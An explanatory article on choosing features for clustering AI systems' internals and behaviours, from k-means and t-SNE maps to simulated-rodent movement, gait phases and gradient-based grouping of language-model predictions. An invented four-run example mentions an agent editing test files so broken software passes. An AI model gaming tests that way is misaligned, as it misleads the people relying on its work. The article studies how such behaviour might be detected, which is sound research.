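# Choosing features for unsupervised clustering of AI models' internals and behaviours

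## How the choice of features decides what clustering finds

Clustering, or cluster analysis, is a family of statistical methods for dividing items into groups that are not defined in advance, so that the items in one group resemble each other more than they resemble the rest. Biologists use it to delimit species, doctors to classify diseases and businesses to divide up a market. AI researchers use it because they have far more material than they can read: the text that language models write, the actions that AI systems take, and the numbers a model computes as it runs. (Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that produce text by predicting one fragment after another.) Researchers hope the groups will show what kinds of behaviour exist before anyone has decided what to look for.

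A clustering method works on features, which are numbers that each measure something about an item. It treats two items as similar when their features are close, so whoever supplies the features decides what similarity means. The statistician Hennig (2015) writes in *Clustering strategy and method selection* that "the variables involved in clustering define the meaning of the clusters". In Hennig's view, choosing and preparing the data sometimes matters more than choosing the method.

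*What are the true clusters?* (Hennig, 2015) gives the example of a data set of students, with their marks in each course and some facts about their backgrounds. One researcher might cluster the students by their science marks, another by their humanities marks, a third by their backgrounds, and a fourth by everything at once. Each choice will group the students differently, and no automatic technique can determine which grouping the researcher should want.

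### The items and the numbers that stand for them

The items that AI researchers cluster vary widely in size. The smallest is usually the token, a word or piece of a word that a language model reads or writes as a single unit. Researchers also cluster sentences from a model's written reasoning, whole answers, and entire conversations with users. For an agent (a language model that works on a task by itself, running commands and editing files), the item may be a single action or a complete run. For a neural network that controls a simulated body, the item may be a moment of movement.

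Some features of these items are simple counts, such as the number of words in an answer. Others come from a neural network, and four kinds of these are common enough to need explaining.

Activations are the numbers that a network's internal units take while it processes an input. They differ from the network's weights, which are set during training and stay fixed while the model is in use. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, each token has a list of numbers that passes through the layers, and each layer reads the list and adds to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes this list, the residual stream, as a shared communication channel. A researcher can copy the list at a chosen layer and use it as the token's features.

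An embedding is also a list of numbers, but it represents a whole text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, for example, De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn 485,900 paragraphs of the Simple English Wikipedia into lists of 768 numbers each. They point out that any biases in the language model pass into the data.

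A gradient describes how a model would learn from an example. The loss measures how badly the model predicted the example, and the gradient has one number for each weight, showing how much a small change to that weight would change the loss. Two examples with similar gradients would push the weights in similar directions during training, even if the texts look nothing alike.

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It converts an activation list $h$ into a much longer list $z$ in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild $h$ from $z$. In the standard version that Barez and colleagues give, training minimises

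$$\lVert h - D(z)\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

where $D(z)$ is the rebuilt activation. The first term punishes bad rebuilding and the second punishes having many large entries in $z$, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. Each entry of $z$ is a latent. Because only a few latents are active at a time, a person can often read one as a single property of the text, say a mention of a particular city.

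Features can be expert-chosen or data-driven. Expert-chosen features are measurements that a person picks because theory or experience suggests they matter, such as the number of steps in a run or the angle of a knee. Data-driven features, such as activations, embeddings, gradients and latents, come from a model or a learning procedure, without a person listing them one by one. Someone still has to decide which model and which layer to use, and neither kind of feature is neutral. Hennig sees a place for automatic variable selection when the aim is exploration, or when someone suspects that some variables are only noise. He thinks it is a mistake when researchers already know what their clusters are supposed to mean. For example, a study of social classes has to include income whether or not income falls into neat groups.

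In clustering, a feature is a measurement used to sort items, but interpretability researchers, who study the insides of neural networks, use the word differently. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations, typically a direction, that predicts the presence of a concept and affects the model's behaviour when someone manipulates it. Usage also varies within the field. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four uses: a single neuron, a direction, a unit of a sparse autoencoder, and a node in a circuit (a part of the network that carries out some computation). *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, is typical of the third use. Its researchers inspected random samples of 50 neurons and 50 "features" from a sparse autoencoder, and found the neurons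 much harder to interpret because they tended to respond in several unrelated contexts. "We clustered the features" may therefore mean that the directions were the items being sorted, not the measurements used to sort them. Reserving "feature" for what goes into the clustering method, and calling a unit of a sparse autoencoder a latent, helps avoid this confusion.

### How a method turns numbers into groups

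The best-known clustering method is k-means. The user names a number of clusters, $k$, and the method looks for the grouping that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ \sum_{x_i \in C_j} \lVert x_i - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

$x_i$ is the list of features for item $i$, $C_j$ is the $j$-th cluster, and $\mu_j$ is that cluster's centre, the average of its members. The term inside the sums is a squared distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between the item and the centre on each feature. In practice, a program starts with $k$ centres, assigns every item to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its new members, and repeats until nothing changes. The result may not be the best grouping overall, so programs usually try several sets of starting centres.

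Hierarchical clustering builds a tree instead, typically by repeatedly merging the two closest groups, and the user gets clusters by cutting the tree at some height. The result depends heavily on how the distance between groups is measured. Single linkage uses the distance between their nearest members, while complete linkage uses the distance between their farthest. Spectral clustering starts from a network of links between similar items. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007) describes a procedure that derives a matrix from those links, uses the matrix's eigenvectors to give each item a few new coordinates, and runs ordinary k-means on them. Density-based methods treat crowded regions as clusters and sparse regions as the borders between them. The user usually doesn't have to choose the number of clusters but must choose how large a neighbourhood to examine, which Hennig remarks is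 often no easier.

These methods can disagree about the same data even when all of them work correctly. A common example is a ball of points surrounded by a ring of points. Most people see the ball and the ring as two clusters, but k-means, set to find two clusters, divides the points differently. Authors often present this as proof that k-means fails. Hennig replies that the largest distances are between points on opposite sides of the ring, so anyone who wants the members of a cluster to be near each other has good reason not to count the ring as one. *An empirical comparison and characterisation of nine popular clustering methods* (2021), which tested the nine methods on 42 real data sets, treats each method as having its own implicit definition of a cluster.

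Hennig also distinguishes two aims of clustering. One is to discover divisions that really exist, as with species. The other is to split up data conveniently, as with market segments, where gaps between the groups don't matter much. He thinks the line between these aims is blurry, since even someone looking for real divisions must decide which ones count. A real division also may not show up as clusters. If men and women give much the same answers to an attitude survey, for example, no method will recover the two sexes from the answers.

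### Four agent runs, grouped two ways

An invented example shows how much the choice of features can affect the clusters when the method stays fixed. Suppose an AI agent tries four times to repair a piece of software. For each run, a researcher records the number of steps the agent took and the number of edits it made to the test files, which check whether the software works. These edits can be innocent, but a safety researcher might care a good deal about them because an agent can also alter a test so that broken software passes. The runs, written as (steps, test-file edits), are A (10, 0), B (12, 5), C (50, 0) and D (52, 5).

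There are two sensible ways to split the four runs into two groups. Pairing A with B and C with D separates short runs from long ones, while pairing A with C and B with D separates runs that left the tests unchanged from runs that changed them.

On the raw numbers, k-means groups the runs by length. The centre of A and B is (11, 2.5), and each run is 1 step and 2.5 edits from it, so its squared distance is 1 + 6.25 = 7.25. C and D are just as far from their own centre, so the total for the four runs is 29. Pairing by edits puts the centre of A and C at (30, 0), 20 steps from either run, and the total rises to 4 × 400 = 1,600. The edits hardly affect the grouping because they range over 5 units while the steps range over 42.

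The usual remedy is to standardise each feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of spread (about 20.0 for steps and 2.5 for edits). Both features then carry equal weight, and pairing by edits becomes the better grouping, with a total squared distance of 3.99 against 4.01 for pairing by steps. The groupings would tie without the two-step differences between A and B and between C and D. A program that started with one centre among the short runs and one among the long runs would still stop at pairing by steps.

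| Features given to k-means | Sum when pairing by steps (AB, CD) | Sum when pairing by edits (AC, BD) | Lower sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw steps and edits | 29 | 1,600 | Steps |
| Both standardised | 4.01 | 3.99 | Edits |
| Both rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 | Edits |
| Edits only | 25 | 0 | Edits |
| All standardised, with run length measured three times | 4.03 | 11.97 | Steps |

If the researcher drops the step count, only the edits matter, and pairing the runs by edits fits perfectly. The last row shows what happens if the researcher instead adds two features, the minutes each run took and the number of words the agent wrote, and both rise in exact proportion to the steps. These features add no new information about the runs, but length now counts three times, so k-means returns to sorting by length. Anyone who collects every available measurement risks this. Some distance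 measures correct for it. The Mahalanobis distance, for example, counts information shared by several features only once. Hennig objects that the weights then depend on how the features correlate and not on what they mean.

Standardising features isn't always fairer. Hennig gives the example of a questionnaire on which people rate items from 1 to 10. If nearly everyone answers between 4 and 7 on an item, perhaps they found it uninteresting, and it seems right for it to have little influence. Standardising would inflate those small differences until they counted as much as the differences on any other item.

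### Scoring a clustering

With only two features, anyone can draw the data and look. With hundreds, researchers lean on numerical scores, and the commonest is the silhouette score. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, state it as follows. For item $i$, let $a(i)$ be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and let $b(i)$ be its average distance to the members of whichever other cluster is nearest. Then

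$$s(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\, b(i)\}}$$

An item alone in its cluster scores zero by convention. The score for a clustering is the average over all items and ranges from −1 to 1. Values near 1 mean the clusters are tight and far apart, values near zero mean they are barely separated, and negative values mean they overlap.

In the four-run example, pairing by steps on the raw numbers gets a high silhouette score of 0.87, while pairing by edits gets −0.43. If the steps are left out, pairing by edits scores 1, the maximum. With both features standardised, each pairing scores 0.17. The silhouette score can therefore show which grouping is tidier for a given set of features, but not whether those features were the right ones, because every distance in the formula depends on them. *Clustrophile 2* (Cavallo and Demiralp, 2018), which presents an interactive clustering tool, similarly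 criticises all scores of this type for leaving out the analyst's goals and prior knowledge. Other tests, such as repeating the analysis on fresh data, can help somewhat more in judging the choice of features.

### Maps that distort distance

Papers that report clusters very often include a flat map on which each item is a dot and the dots form islands. Most of these maps come from two methods, t-SNE and UMAP, which place items with many features in two dimensions (occasionally a few more) so that close neighbours stay close. De Bodt and colleagues describe the process as a physical system in which neighbours attract each other and all points repel each other until they settle. UMAP uses stronger attraction, so its islands are more compact. Confusingly, papers call these maps "embeddings" too.

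The maps do not preserve distance, so the gap between two groups on a map is weak evidence of how far apart they were in the original data. De Bodt and colleagues, including Leland McInnes, one of UMAP's creators, advise researchers to treat a flat map as a source of hypotheses and not to run clustering on it, because the clustering will pick up the map's distortions along with the structure of the data.

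Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE maps can show clusters that barely exist in the data. For any clustered data set, there is another whose silhouette score is an arbitrarily small fraction of the first one's, and for which t-SNE can produce exactly the same maps. This is possible because adding a constant to all the squared distances between items does not change t-SNE's output. A large enough constant makes all the items almost equally far apart, so the clusters nearly vanish from the data but remain on the map. Bergam and colleagues constructed such a data set for a real one of 2,638 cells, and the two maps were hard to tell apart. They also found the opposite failure, in which adding one badly placed point to clustered data made the clusters disappear from the map.

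The maps can still be useful. Earlier proofs, which Bergam and colleagues cite, show that t-SNE displays clusters that are round and well separated in the data. But islands on the map don't necessarily correspond to groups in the original features.

### Where the analyst chooses

Hennig reports the statistician Glenn Milligan's 1996 list of seven decisions in a cluster analysis, and Cavallo and Demiralp give a similar list for data scientists. For AI models, six choices affect the result most.

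1. The unit. A long conversation about cooking that includes one request for help with a cyberattack is a single item if the unit is the conversation, and will probably land among the recipes. If the unit is the message, the request can stand apart.

2. The measurements. The four runs fall into different pairs depending on whether steps, edits or both go in, and a third measurement could have produced yet another split.

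3. The scale. Besides standardising, this covers any transformation of a feature. In one study of social classes, Hennig and a colleague took the logarithm of people's savings, so that doubling one's savings would count the same for rich and poor. Since zero has no logarithm, they first had to add a small constant. Adding 1 dollar would have opened a wide gap between people with no savings and people with a few hundred dollars, and many methods would have made the first group a cluster of its own. They added 50, on the grounds that the difference isn't socially important.

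4. Compression. Distances between long lists of numbers tend to be all alike, which makes it hard to tell near from far, so researchers often shorten the lists first. The standard tool, principal component analysis, keeps the directions along which the data vary most. Hennig warns that this criterion has no connection with clusters and can throw away the information that separates them. The loss can be large: for the Wikipedia paragraphs, the top two directions held less than 7 per cent of the variation. Some researchers now cluster on UMAP maps of five to ten dimensions, an approach that de Bodt and colleagues call promising but in need of more study.

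5. The number of clusters. The k-means sum cannot settle this, because allowing more clusters can always push it lower, down to zero when every item has a cluster to itself. With hierarchical methods the same choice reappears as the height at which to cut the tree.

6. The names. An algorithm returns numbered groups, and a category exists only once a person, or nowadays often a language model, has looked at the members and described what they share. Cavallo and Demiralp's tool labels each cluster with its most central item and leaves it to the user to write something better. In the four-run example, "runs that edited test files" is a fair name for the group containing B and D. "Runs that cheated" would be a claim about what the agent was doing, and neither feature measured that.

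## Simulated bodies grouped by posture, speed and timing

Simulated bodies make a good first case because a researcher can record every joint angle and force exactly, then watch a video to check whether a group of moments fits its label. Researchers can also borrow methods from biologists, who have long had to divide the continuous movement of animals into units such as running or grooming. Many biologists now use clustering to do this.

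*Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent* (Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues, 2019) applied those methods to an artificial network. The team, from DeepMind and Harvard, built a simulated rat from measurements of laboratory rats, with 38 controllable degrees of freedom (independent ways to move). A single neural network controlled the body, using a small camera image from the head and information about the body's position. It learned four tasks by trial and error: running along a corridor and jumping over gaps, collecting orbs in a maze, climbing out of a hilly bowl, and touching an orb twice with a forepaw, 800 milliseconds apart. The network received no signal naming the task and had to infer it from the camera images.

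### Sixty measurements of a moving rat

Joint angles describe a pose, but a rat can pass through the same pose while running and while turning. Merel and colleagues therefore built features for both posture and movement, in two steps.

For posture, they used principal component analysis to compress the joint angles into 15 numbers and the joint positions into another 15. Each number measures how strongly the body displays one common pattern of posture. For movement, they put each of these 30 numbers through a wavelet transform, which measures how strongly the number oscillates at various frequencies around a given moment. With 25 frequencies, each set of 15 posture numbers became 375 movement numbers, which they compressed to 15 again. This gave 30 movement features, for a total of 60 features.

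Experts designed these features, but principal component analysis computed the exact mixtures of joints from the data. The researchers chose to measure joints, picked the frequencies (1 to 25 cycles per second, or hertz) and kept 15 components each time. They also combined posture with movement, because they had found in other work that this distinguishes animal behaviours better.

The team drew a t-SNE map of the 60 features and divided it by watershed clustering, which puts borders where the points are sparse. They labelled the clusters by hand and found that the simulated rat reared, jumped, ran, climbed and spun, much as real rodents do.

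The map is weak evidence for the features, although Merel and colleagues present it as validation because different behaviours occupied different regions. The labels belong to clusters that an algorithm drew on the same map, so the labelled regions were bound to look separate. The advice of de Bodt and colleagues against clustering on a flat map applies here too. The videos are better evidence, because a viewer can see the animal rear or spin. The team also found that the simulated rat gallops at 4 to 5 strides per second, as laboratory rats do. This is good evidence that the movement is realistic, but it doesn't show that the borders between clusters are in the right places.

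### The same runs at two speeds

Changing the frequencies produced the more interesting result. Besides the 1 to 25 hertz features, Merel and colleagues computed a fast set from 5 to 25 hertz, which captures movements that repeat every 40 to 200 milliseconds, and a slow set from 0.3 to 5 hertz, which captures movements that repeat every 0.2 to about 3 seconds, including a galloping stride. They then plotted the four tasks on the first two principal components of each set.

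The tasks overlapped a good deal on the fast features and were further apart on the slow ones. The team concluded that the network reuses similar small movements but organises them differently for each task, and they needed both sets of features to see this. A researcher who made no mistake in the analysis might still have reported that the four tasks share one repertoire of behaviour if they had only the fast features, or that each task has its own if they had only the slow ones.

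The comparison rests mainly on plots of two components rather than a count of the clusters that the tasks share, so it doesn't show how much of the repertoire is common to all four. But the general pattern has also been seen in real animals. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026), a study of fruit flies, cites work across several species in which fine-grained behavioural states help to predict what happens over short periods and coarser groupings help over longer ones.

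### Using behaviour clusters to compare layers

Merel and colleagues also used clusters to find out what different parts of the network represent. The network's core combined the inputs and learned to predict reward. A policy module of one to three layers turned the core's output into movements. The units in one layer don't correspond to the units in another, so comparing them one by one would be meaningless.

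Merel and colleagues used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. Normally a researcher presents separate items, such as pictures of objects, and measures which of them produce similar activity in a brain region. Two regions are alike if the pictures that produce similar activity in one also do so in the other. Behaviour is continuous, so Merel and colleagues had to divide it up first. They ran k-means with 50 clusters on each of eight sets of features, including joint angles, forces and the 60 features above, rather than reusing the hand-labelled clusters.

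For each of the 50 clusters, they averaged a layer's activity over all the moments in that cluster. Stacking these averages gives a matrix $X$ with 50 rows, and $XX^\top$ is then a 50-by-50 table of how similar the layer's activity is for every pair of clusters. A second layer, or the behavioural features themselves, gives another table $YY^\top$. The team compared the tables with an index called centred kernel alignment:

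$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle XX^\top, YY^\top\rangle}{\lVert XX^\top\rVert_F\,\lVert YY^\top\rVert_F}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two tables, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the tables' overall size. The index is 1 when the two tables have the same pattern.

The policy layers matched the fast movement features better than the core did, while the core matched slow features better than fast ones. In networks with three policy layers, the layer nearest the output had the strongest match with fast features, and the layer nearest the core had the strongest with slow ones. The policy layers also represented shared behaviours similarly across tasks, but the core mostly didn't.

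These results depend on the clustering, which determines which moments are averaged together. Merel and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear in advance how to divide continuous behaviour, and think there are probably many natural ways to do it. To compare the two tasks, they also had to drop every cluster that appeared in only one of them, so the similarity they found applies only to behaviours that occur in both.

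They also had evidence that doesn't rely on the 50 clusters. In the double-touch task, they froze chosen units at their average activity. Freezing 64 of the 128 units in the last policy layer disrupted a spinning jump that one version of the network used to reach the orb. Freezing units in the core left the jump intact, but the rat sometimes missed the orb. They could also trigger extra spins by overwriting a layer's activity with activity recorded during spinning, and this worked more reliably in layers closer to the output. They froze units in only two trained networks, but the results support the same division, with goals in the core and movements in the policy layers.

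### Dividing a gait into phases

Walking is cyclic, so its natural units may be the phases of a gait, such as stance (foot on the ground) and swing (foot in the air). *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies* (Yasui, Matsuki and Sato, 2026) looked for phases in the behaviour of a trained policy, the network that turns a body's current state into its next action. The body was HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional simulated runner with one front leg and one back leg. Its state is 17 numbers for height, angles and speeds, and each action is a set of six joint torques.

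They recorded 5,000 steps, placed them on a two-dimensional UMAP map using the state alone, and ran hierarchical clustering on the map with every number of clusters from 2 to 20. They kept ten clusters, the number that made the next cluster easiest to predict from the current one. Images of the body in each cluster showed a recognisable sequence, from flight to landing on the front leg to pulling in the back leg and taking off again. Nine of the ten clusters led to one particular next cluster more than 70 per cent of the time. The tenth was a take-off cluster of 546 steps, of which 276 led directly back to the start of the cycle and 244 led into a longer cycle with an extra landing and jump.

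The method did not carry over to two other standard bodies, the four-legged Ant and the two-legged Walker2D. Yasui, Matuki and Sato (2026) suggest two reasons in *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies*. First, clustering on the state alone may merge steps that have similar postures but lead to different movements. Second, the rule for choosing the number of clusters can favour a clustering with one very large cluster, because the next cluster is very easy to predict when the body nearly always stays in the same one.

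To fix the first problem, they described each step by its state, action, next state and next action, which raises the number of features for HalfCheetah from 17 to 46. They standardised the features, joined them into one list and divided it by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the list, so that the total variance would not grow with the number of features. Dividing everything by one constant shrinks all distances equally, so it doesn't change which steps are neighbours. The balance between posture and action still depends on how many features each contributes, which for HalfCheetah is 34 for states and 12 for actions.

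The added features help by changing the distances between steps. Two nearly identical postures that lead to very different actions are close together on the state features and far apart on the extended ones. Unless someone adds noise, the new features all follow from the state features, because the policy computes its action from the state, and the simulator computes the next state from the state and the action. Like the redundant measures of run length in the four-run example, they can regroup the items without adding information about them, but here the regrouping is deliberate and done for a good reason.

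To close the loophole, Yasui and colleagues replaced the old rule with a quantity they call external concentration:

$$C_{\text{ext}}(K) = \sum_{i} w_i\,(1-P_{ii})\,\max_{j\neq i} P_{ij}$$

Here $w_i$ is the share of steps in cluster $i$, and $P_{ij}$ is the probability that a step in cluster $i$ leads to cluster $j$. The value is high when the body leaves each cluster quickly and nearly always goes to the same next one. To avoid too many clusters, they rescaled both $C_{\text{ext}}$ and the number of clusters $K$ to run from 0 to 1, and chose the $K$ with the largest difference between them.

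They also wanted to know whether the steps formed a ring on the map, as a repeating gait should. Their measure of this, rotational regularity, is

$$\mathcal{R} = \Bigl|\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t} \sin\theta_t\,\Bigr|$$

The sum covers only the $m$ steps at which the body changes cluster. For each such step $t$, one arrow runs from the centre of the map to the point for step $t$, and a second runs from there to the point for the next step. $\theta_t$ is the angle from the first arrow to the second. Its sine is positive for anticlockwise movement around the centre and negative for clockwise. $\mathcal{R}$ is close to 1 if nearly all the movement is in the same direction, and close to 0 if the two directions cancel out.

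An ablation, in which the researchers tested each change separately, gave these values of $\mathcal{R}$, averaged over ten random seeds:

| Features | Rule for number of clusters | Ant | HalfCheetah | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State only | Old | 0.371 ± 0.146 | 0.614 ± 0.206 | 0.403 ± 0.256 |
| State only | New | 0.390 ± 0.147 | 0.613 ± 0.208 | 0.352 ± 0.207 |
| Extended | Old | 0.645 ± 0.312 | 0.762 ± 0.172 | 0.464 ± 0.236 |
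| Extended | New | 0.670 ± 0.292 | 0.756 ± 0.191 | 0.476 ± 0.209 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the extended features. On Ant, they alone raised $\mathcal{R}$ from 0.371 to 0.645, while the new rule alone raised it only to 0.390.

The spread is wide, though. If the ± figures are standard deviations and the seeds are independent, the gain from the extended features on Ant is about 2.5 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference between two such averages). The ratio is about 1.7 on HalfCheetah and about 0.5 on Walker2D. So the extended features probably help on Ant and may well help on HalfCheetah, but the Walker2D result could easily be chance.

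### Whether the new scores are fairer

The new method looks worse by silhouette score on two of the simulated bodies. With both changes in place, the score fell from 0.474 to 0.422 on Ant and from 0.543 to 0.493 on Walker2D, but rose slightly on HalfCheetah, from 0.665 to 0.693.

Yasui and colleagues make a good argument that the silhouette score is the wrong test. A gait is a continuous loop, so its phases have no gaps between them. Cutting the loop into more pieces brings each piece closer to its neighbours, which tends to lower the score whether or not the pieces are real phases. The number of clusters did rise on the two bodies where the score fell, from 6.0 to 10.3 on Ant and from 6.3 to 12.3 on Walker2D, and it barely changed on HalfCheetah. The two methods also use different features, so their silhouette scores are based on different distances.

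But $C_{\text{ext}}$ has the opposite bias. Suppose a perfectly regular gait takes $n$ steps and a researcher cuts it into $K$ equal phases, each $n/K$ steps long. At each step, the body leaves its phase with probability $K/n$, and it always goes to the same next phase, so $C_{\text{ext}}$ is $(K/n)^2$. For a gait of 20 steps, $C_{\text{ext}}$ is 0.06 with five phases and 0.25 with ten, although the gait is the same. Some of the rise on Ant (0.174 to 0.462) and Walker2D (0.007 to 0.023) may therefore come from having more clusters.

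The evaluation is also somewhat circular, because the new method uses $C_{\text{ext}}$ to choose the number of clusters, and Yasui and colleagues then use $C_{\text{ext}}$ to show that the method is better. The ablation partly avoids this problem, since on Ant the extended features raised $C_{\text{ext}}$ to 0.298 even under the old rule. But each step's features now include the next state and next action, which are also half of the next step's features, so steps in the same cluster will tend to have similar successors partly because of how the features were built.

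$\mathcal{R}$ is more independent, because the method doesn't optimise it, but it mostly describes the map. The clusters only determine which steps are counted, so a neat ring would score well however it was divided into clusters. $\mathcal{R}$ can support the claim that the extended features reveal a cycle, but not the claim that the cycle has ten phases instead of six.

Both measures also assume that a good description of the behaviour is a regular cycle. This assumption is reasonable for steady walking but would be a poor one for a body that waits, stumbles or chooses between several next moves. It also fits poorly with the earlier HalfCheetah result. One of the main findings there was a take-off phase that led to two different cycles, but $C_{\text{ext}}$ gives a lower score to any phase with two common successors. In that first study, Yasui and colleagues left tasks without a repeating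 cycle to future work.

HalfCheetah probably gives the fairest comparison, because both methods found about eight clusters there. The new method did better on all three scores, but by only one to two standard errors each. The images of the bodies also suggest a modest improvement. On Walker2D, both methods showed one leg dragging like a rod while the other pulled in, kicked and landed, but the new method divided this motion more finely. A more direct test would compare the phases with when each foot touches the ground, which the simulator already computes.

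### How many behaviours, and what to call them

HalfCheetah also shows how much the categories depend on the length of time the features cover. In *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compress sequences of up to 50 states and actions into a set of codes, and clustered the codes. They also found ten groups, but these included "bounding gait" and "falling with recovery", whereas a HalfCheetah phase in the follow-up by Yasui and colleagues lasted roughly one step. The policies differed as well, since Rishav and colleagues used partly trained ones that fell over more. They adjusted one setting until people could easily interpret the clusters, but still found some hard to identify by eye.

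Researchers who study real animals have the same trouble. Mlost, Dawli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of unsupervised learning algorithms for the classification of behavior*, ran four popular methods on the same videos of mice and got 12, 24, 25 and 40 clusters. They could not compare the methods on a particular behaviour such as rearing, because no cluster corresponded to it consistently. One method spread rearing over four clusters, only two of which contained nothing else. Their results also support the complaint about silhouette scores, because Keypoint-MoSeq, which models sequences of movement, had by far the worst score but was one of the two best methods at matching people's labels for the videos.

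Researchers often set the level of detail directly. *From eye to AI* (Chindemi, Bellone and Girard, 2025), a review of research on rodent social behaviour, describes a "stickiness" setting in Keypoint-MoSeq that makes behaviours longer or shorter, and notes that using it well takes expertise and repeated testing. It also says that researchers still choose which body parts to track largely by intuition. In the 2025 study *Social context restructures behavioral syntax in mice*, the researchers adjusted the stickiness setting until the typical behaviour lasted about 400 milliseconds, so the results cannot show that mouse behaviour naturally comes in units of that length.

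In the same study, the researchers named each of 32 behaviours after watching 24 example videos of it. They did this before any further analysis, so that the results could not influence the names. They also reported how well each name fitted. "Dart forward" described 20 of its 24 videos. "Turn left" was the best name available for another behaviour but described only 17 of 24, and some of those 17 showed a mouse coming down from rearing.

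Ke, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *BehaviorVLM* that clusters based on body movements alone are often hard to interpret. They deliberately divide videos of mice into too many short clips, have a model that processes video describe each one, and have a language model merge the clips whose descriptions match. The final categories therefore depend on what the models can detect and describe, as well as on the original features.

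Human judgement is a limited check on any of these names, because people disagree with each other. Chindemi and colleagues compared several people's labels for the same videos of mice and found an average agreement of 0.79 on the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts both missed and mistaken labels. People mostly agreed on whether a behaviour had occurred, but much less on when it started and stopped. The review suggests that an algorithm that matches one person's labels more closely than other people do may just have learned that person's habits.

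## Language-model predictions grouped by gradients, loss histories and susceptibilities

A viewer can check a cluster of rat movements by watching the video, but nobody can watch a language model make a prediction. A model can also reach the same next token in several ways. It might predict "4" by continuing a numbered list, copying a phrase from earlier in the document, or adding 1 and 3. Embeddings would mostly sort these predictions by the subject of the text, so researchers who want to sort them by how the model reaches its answer need features that depend on the model's inner workings.

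Four research teams have built such features from the loss. Each item is a token with the text before it, and its loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token. The teams reasoned that if two predictions rely on the same part of the model, their losses should change in similar ways when the model's weights change. They measured this through the loss's gradient, its history over training, that history split by direction in weight space, and its response to small random shifts in the weights.

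### Gradients as features

The first of these methods, Quanta Discovery from Gradients, came from a theory about why bigger models do better. As models grow, their average loss falls smoothly, yet individual abilities can appear suddenly. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that models learn a long series of separate skills, called quanta, and that the smooth curve is an average over many small jumps. They developed the method to look for these skills in a real model.

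If the model uses the same internal module for two predictions, both gradients should be large for that module's weights and close to zero for most others. The method has four steps.

1. For each prediction $i$, compute the gradient $g_i$ of its loss with respect to the model's weights.
2. Divide the gradient by its length, giving $\hat g_i = g_i / \lVert g_i \rVert$, so that only its direction counts.
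3. For every pair of predictions, compute the cosine similarity $c_{ij} = \hat g_i \cdot \hat g_j$, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Convert it to an angular similarity, $1 - \arccos(c_{ij})/\pi$, which runs from 0 to 1.
4. Run spectral clustering on the table of similarities, with the number of clusters set to 400.

Michaud and colleagues applied this to 10,000 tokens and a small model from Pythia, a family of language models all trained on the Pile, a public text collection. The model had 19 million weights, not counting the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back. The researchers left out the gradients of those layers because these gradients may reflect the input and output more than the computation in between.

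They also kept only tokens with a loss below 0.1, meaning the model gave the right token a probability above 90 per cent, since a model that gets a prediction wrong may have no mechanism for it. They dropped tokens that the model could get right by copying a three-token sequence from earlier in the text, because these are very common and early tests suggested that the method grouped them poorly. The clusters therefore cover only what the model predicts confidently and without simple copying.

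Many of the clusters were coherent, though not all. Most contained predictions of a single token, usually made for one recognisable reason. Some were more abstract, such as a cluster of predictions that continued numerical sequences with many different numbers. In a second model, trained on simple children's stories, one cluster contained predictions of "time" after "Once upon a", and another contained predictions of nouns that the story had already mentioned.

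Michaud and colleagues put each token in one cluster, and so assume that each prediction depends on one skill. They call such predictions monogenic, after traits that depend on a single gene, but say the assumption is probably unrealistic. When they followed individual tokens across models of increasing size, the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes, which suggests that several skills contribute. They kept only low-loss tokens partly to try to find the monogenic ones.

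They also tried the method on an artificial task with 500 known subtasks. Gradients were more similar within a subtask than between subtasks, but the cluster sizes did not follow the subtask frequencies built into the data. On a log-log plot of cluster size against rank, the slope was about −1.1 instead of the expected −1.4. Cluster size is therefore a poor guide to how often a model uses a skill, even where the clusters make sense.

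*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) later adopted the method to find circuits, clustering predictions from the 70-million-parameter Pythia model with activations, gradients or both as features. For each cluster, the researchers then looked for the sparse autoencoder latents that mattered most to its predictions by estimating the effect of setting each latent to zero. This produced thousands of circuits without anyone choosing a behaviour in advance.

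The circuits showed that some clusters that looked like a single skill from the text alone combined several mechanisms. One cluster contained predictions of the next item in a sequence. Some of its latents responded to sequences in general, while others responded to a narrow pattern, such as "A3" followed later by another "A", which makes "4" likely. Another cluster contained predictions of the word "to". One latent promoted "to" after words that can take an infinitive (as in "decided to"), and another promoted it after the object of a verb ("told her to"). Marks and colleagues describe evaluating such clusters as an important open problem.

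### A test with known skills

Real text doesn't come with a list of the skills needed to predict it, so researchers can only judge whether a cluster looks sensible. In *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (2023), Chen, Roberts and colleagues avoided this problem by using an artificial task whose skills they knew.

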